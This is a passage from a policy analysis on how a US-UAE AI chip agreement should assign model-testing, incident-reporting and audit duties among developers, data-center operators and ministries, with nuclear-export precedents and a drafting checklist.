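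This gap could spread, since Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if other Gulf states get similar treatment. Saudi Arabia already has projects that resemble two of these cases. Humain will run its Nvidia-powered "AI factories" itself and use them to train national models, much like G42 in the second case. In October 2025, Chavez found no announced security agreement for that project between either the companies or the governments. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI the following month. At Humain's joint site with Amazon, Amazon will run the cloud service while Humain builds and runs the models. A developer-only rule would apply to no one at that site, though an operator-only rule would apply to Amazon.

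The table also has no column for Germany. All three rules require a report to the United States, but none requires anyone to warn the government of Germany, where the hospital is. An agreement between the United States and the UAE could easily have the same flaw, because Germany won't take part in the negotiations. The first authority to receive a notice should have to warn the victim's country within a day, or immediately if patients are in danger.

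### Adding a backstop to each duty

A mixed rule would put the testing and reporting clauses into Emirati law, which binds everyone in the country, and repeat them in US law for American companies. The developer would be primarily responsible for testing, the operator would be responsible if the developer failed to do it, and the two would divide the reporting.

This works well for OpenAI's model. OpenAI has to test it, and Oracle has to refuse it if it has no certificate. But OpenAI is also one of the site's two operators, so the rule must say that Oracle does the checking, or OpenAI could approve its own paperwork.

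G42 is both the developer and the operator for its own model, so the backstop has to pass to the Emirati regulator. The regulator may hesitate to confront a company that the national security adviser controls, so a foreign tester and simultaneous notice to Washington matter most in this case.

The Brazilian company would have to test its altered model, but it might not. Core42 would then be the only check. If Core42 asked about the model and the company lied, Core42 would have followed the rule and the attack would still happen. The police would at least have a customer's name, a false declaration and the operator's logs.

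This case also shows a weakness in questioning only "large" tenants, since a single rack of chips can serve a very large model. The operator should have to question anyone who rents a full rack.

The ministry remains the hardest case because it takes on both companies' duties and the regulator overseeing it answers to the same Cabinet. It has the developer's duty to test because it installs the model, and the operator's duty to check because it runs the machines.

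One remedy is to require ministries to run frontier models in data centers managed by a licensed operator, so that someone outside the ministry has to see the certificate. Even having G42 in that role would be better than having no one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended that American AI exports include tools the host can use to evaluate models itself. Its main aim is to build trust in American products, but the same tools would help an Emirati regulator test a Chinese model for a ministry.

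Another remedy is to attach the duty to the chips rather than the buyer. American nuclear agreements do something similar. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that the recipient state normally has to guarantee that safeguards on the material and equipment it receives will continue permanently. A chip agreement could likewise require a test certificate for any frontier model running on the chips, whoever owns the chips.

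The UAE is unlikely to accept American inspectors in its defense ministry, and it could fairly point out that the Pentagon wouldn't tell Abu Dhabi when one of its own models failed. The UAE might accept a narrower duty, under which ministries get a certificate for each frontier model and send a short notice if a failure harms people in another country.

### Contract terms and audits

The contract with Core42, or with a reseller, may be the only document that the Brazilian company signs in the UAE. That contract therefore has to include the company's duties to name its model, declare any changes to it and report serious failures.

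Chavez proposes three layers of control for American AI projects abroad. An agreement between governments would set the outer limits, such as how much computing capacity a project may have. Standard export rules would add audits and reports. Contracts between companies would apply these conditions day to day. Where the host has more control and American companies have less, he would rely more on the government agreement. This fits the four cases, since contracts could provide many of the controls between OpenAI and Oracle, but the ministry has no contract with an American operator or developer.

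Microsoft's agreement with G42 shows how to give contract terms some force. According to Chavez, it provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft wouldn't have to sue in an Emirati court. But arbitration is normally open only to the companies that signed the contract. The German hospital couldn't bring a claim, and Microsoft, which could, owns part of G42. The contract should let the regulator start a claim as well.

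Audits can catch some breaches before anyone is hurt. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) proposed keeping frontier model weights in sealed hardware at Gulf sites, logging every access to them and letting American auditors review the logs. This would help after a theft, but the access logs wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the model. Audit rights should therefore also cover each site's register of models and test reports.

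People disagree about how much American officials can see in the UAE since the July rule. Leber and colleagues wrote that the US government now had less visibility and legal authority there. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has defended the rule and called some of the commentary inaccurate. G42's planned monitoring system could support his side, but it is designed to track chips. Neither side's argument shows whether anyone would notice an untested model.

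A right to audit also does little if nobody is available to do the audits. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but the bureau had layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025, according to the American Security Project. An agreement shouldn't assume BIS can spare a team for every new site. The data center could pay for an independent auditor that both governments approve.

### Losing chips automatically

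BIS expected the July rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, for chips and other goods together. If officials no longer review each shipment, the agreement needs a penalty that takes effect automatically.

Several writers have proposed penalties or conditions of this kind for Gulf deals. War on the Rocks proposes "automatic snapbacks", under which a partner's computing quota would shrink if restricted suppliers, staff or countries became involved in a project. The quota would recover only after someone had verified that the problem was fixed. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* suggests a gentler approach, in which the number of suspected chip diversions would influence the size of future shipments. Regular intelligence assessments would give Emirati officials time to respond to American concerns.

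The commitments proposed in Lawfare in return for chips included limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) also calls for safeguards at Gulf data centers, partly to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing capacity. None of these proposals would cut off chips because of a missing safety test or a hidden incident. A drafter can still make chip supply conditional on commitments, but will have to add these safety failures as grounds for cutting it off.

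If the New Lines formula counted AI incidents instead of diversions, a host that reported ten incidents would get fewer chips than one that concealed them. The UAE should lose nothing for reporting an attack. It should lose chips if a host-linked company or a ministry runs a frontier model without a certificate, or if officials knew about an incident and missed the deadline for reporting it. An auditor can confirm a missing certificate or a late report without judging how dangerous a model is.

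The penalty must also fall on the party that failed in its duty. If OpenAI skipped a test, withholding chips from the UAE would punish a government for an American company's mistake. Fining OpenAI would make more sense.

Even an automatic cutoff works slowly. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) calls the threat of losing future licenses Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. A cluster that replaces its chips evenly would lose between a fifth and a third of them in the first year of a cutoff. A growing site would be hurt sooner, because the cutoff would stop its next phase of expansion. In both cases the dangerous model could keep running on the remaining chips, so somebody would still have to suspend it in an emergency.

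Nuclear law offers a precedent for the wording. According to Kerr and Nikitin, a 1978 US law provided for halting nuclear exports to a country that tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreements. The United States can also demand its equipment back if the other state explodes a device or ends its safeguards agreement. The president can waive some of these restrictions but has to notify Congress. A chip agreement could copy that arrangement, so that the penalty began by default and a president who wanted to spare an ally had to say so in writing. BIS could quickly add such a penalty to the July rule, since export rules of this kind don't need a public comment period.

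The nuclear record also suggests that strict AI terms for the UAE may not last if Washington plans to be lenient with Saudi Arabia. The UAE legally committed not to enrich uranium, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). In August 2026, the Trump administration sent Congress an agreement with Saudi Arabia that lacked key conditions against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal. The UAE's nuclear agreement lets it ask for new talks if a neighbor gets better terms, and it would probably want the same right for AI.

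The host can retaliate as well. Just Security noted in 2025 that a Gulf state that felt cheated could freeze its payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Seizure would be extreme, but the other two are quite plausible. Small penalties that end once the host fixes the problem are less likely to provoke retaliation.

### Whether shared duties let everyone point elsewhere

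A critic could say that mixed rules let each party blame another, while a rule that bound only one party would at least be clear. After the hospital attack, OpenAI might say that Oracle should have noticed the traffic, Oracle that the regulator had approved the site, and the regulator that American officials had reviewed the model. BCCI's supervisors behaved much like this, and the bank's fraud continued for years.

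The critic is right about rules that give the same duty to several parties. Suppose a test costs $3 million, skipping it brings an $8 million fine, and the regulator always finds out. If four parties split the fine equally, each pays $2 million, so none has a financial reason to pay for the test alone. If the developer owes the whole fine, testing saves it $5 million.

Making one party primarily responsible for each duty prevents most cases of parties leaving it to each other. The backstop party then has a smaller duty, such as asking for the certificate, and a separate fine for neglecting it. Oracle's failure to ask wouldn't reduce OpenAI's fine. If Oracle has to step in, it should also be able to recover its costs from OpenAI. Otherwise, OpenAI might rely on Oracle's checks.

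In a related argument about ownership, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say that American officials can worry less about diversion and surveillance if an American company is ultimately "on the hook". But they also warn that American companies see little of what their customers do with the chips. Making Oracle responsible for everything would therefore give the government a company to fine without making an attack on the hospital much less likely.

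Some disputes will remain. If a thief enters through Oracle's network with an OpenAI employee's password, each company can plausibly blame the other. The rule should require whichever company notices first to send the notice, and leave fault to be settled later. The backstop for reporting should also start after a fixed time. If it started only when the first company had "failed", the second could spend a week arguing that the first hadn't failed yet.

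Core42 and the Brazilian company may also disagree about which of them had to test the altered model. The testing clause settles this because it binds whoever removed the safeguards.

### A checklist for a draft agreement

1. For each of the four cases, does the draft name exactly one party that answers first for testing and one that answers first for each kind of incident?
2. Can that party see what it has to report, and does it have access to the model it has to test?
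3. If it does nothing, who acts next, and after how many hours? If both are the same company or part of the same government, the draft needs an outsider.
4. Does the draft cover models that arrive already trained, models that a tenant has altered and models that only a ministry uses?
5. When a host-linked company or a ministry has an incident, does someone outside the host state get the notice at the same time?
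6. Who warns the country where the damage occurs?
7. Do the duties reach the last customer in a chain of resellers, including one that rents a single rack?
8. Can auditors check which models are running as well as where the chips are, and who pays them?
9. Does the penalty start by default, fall on the party that broke the rule and spare a party that reports honestly?
10. Does anyone review the arrangement when the site grows or a company changes owners? Chavez warns that a data center can expand through many small, permitted steps until it is far larger than the one officials approved.
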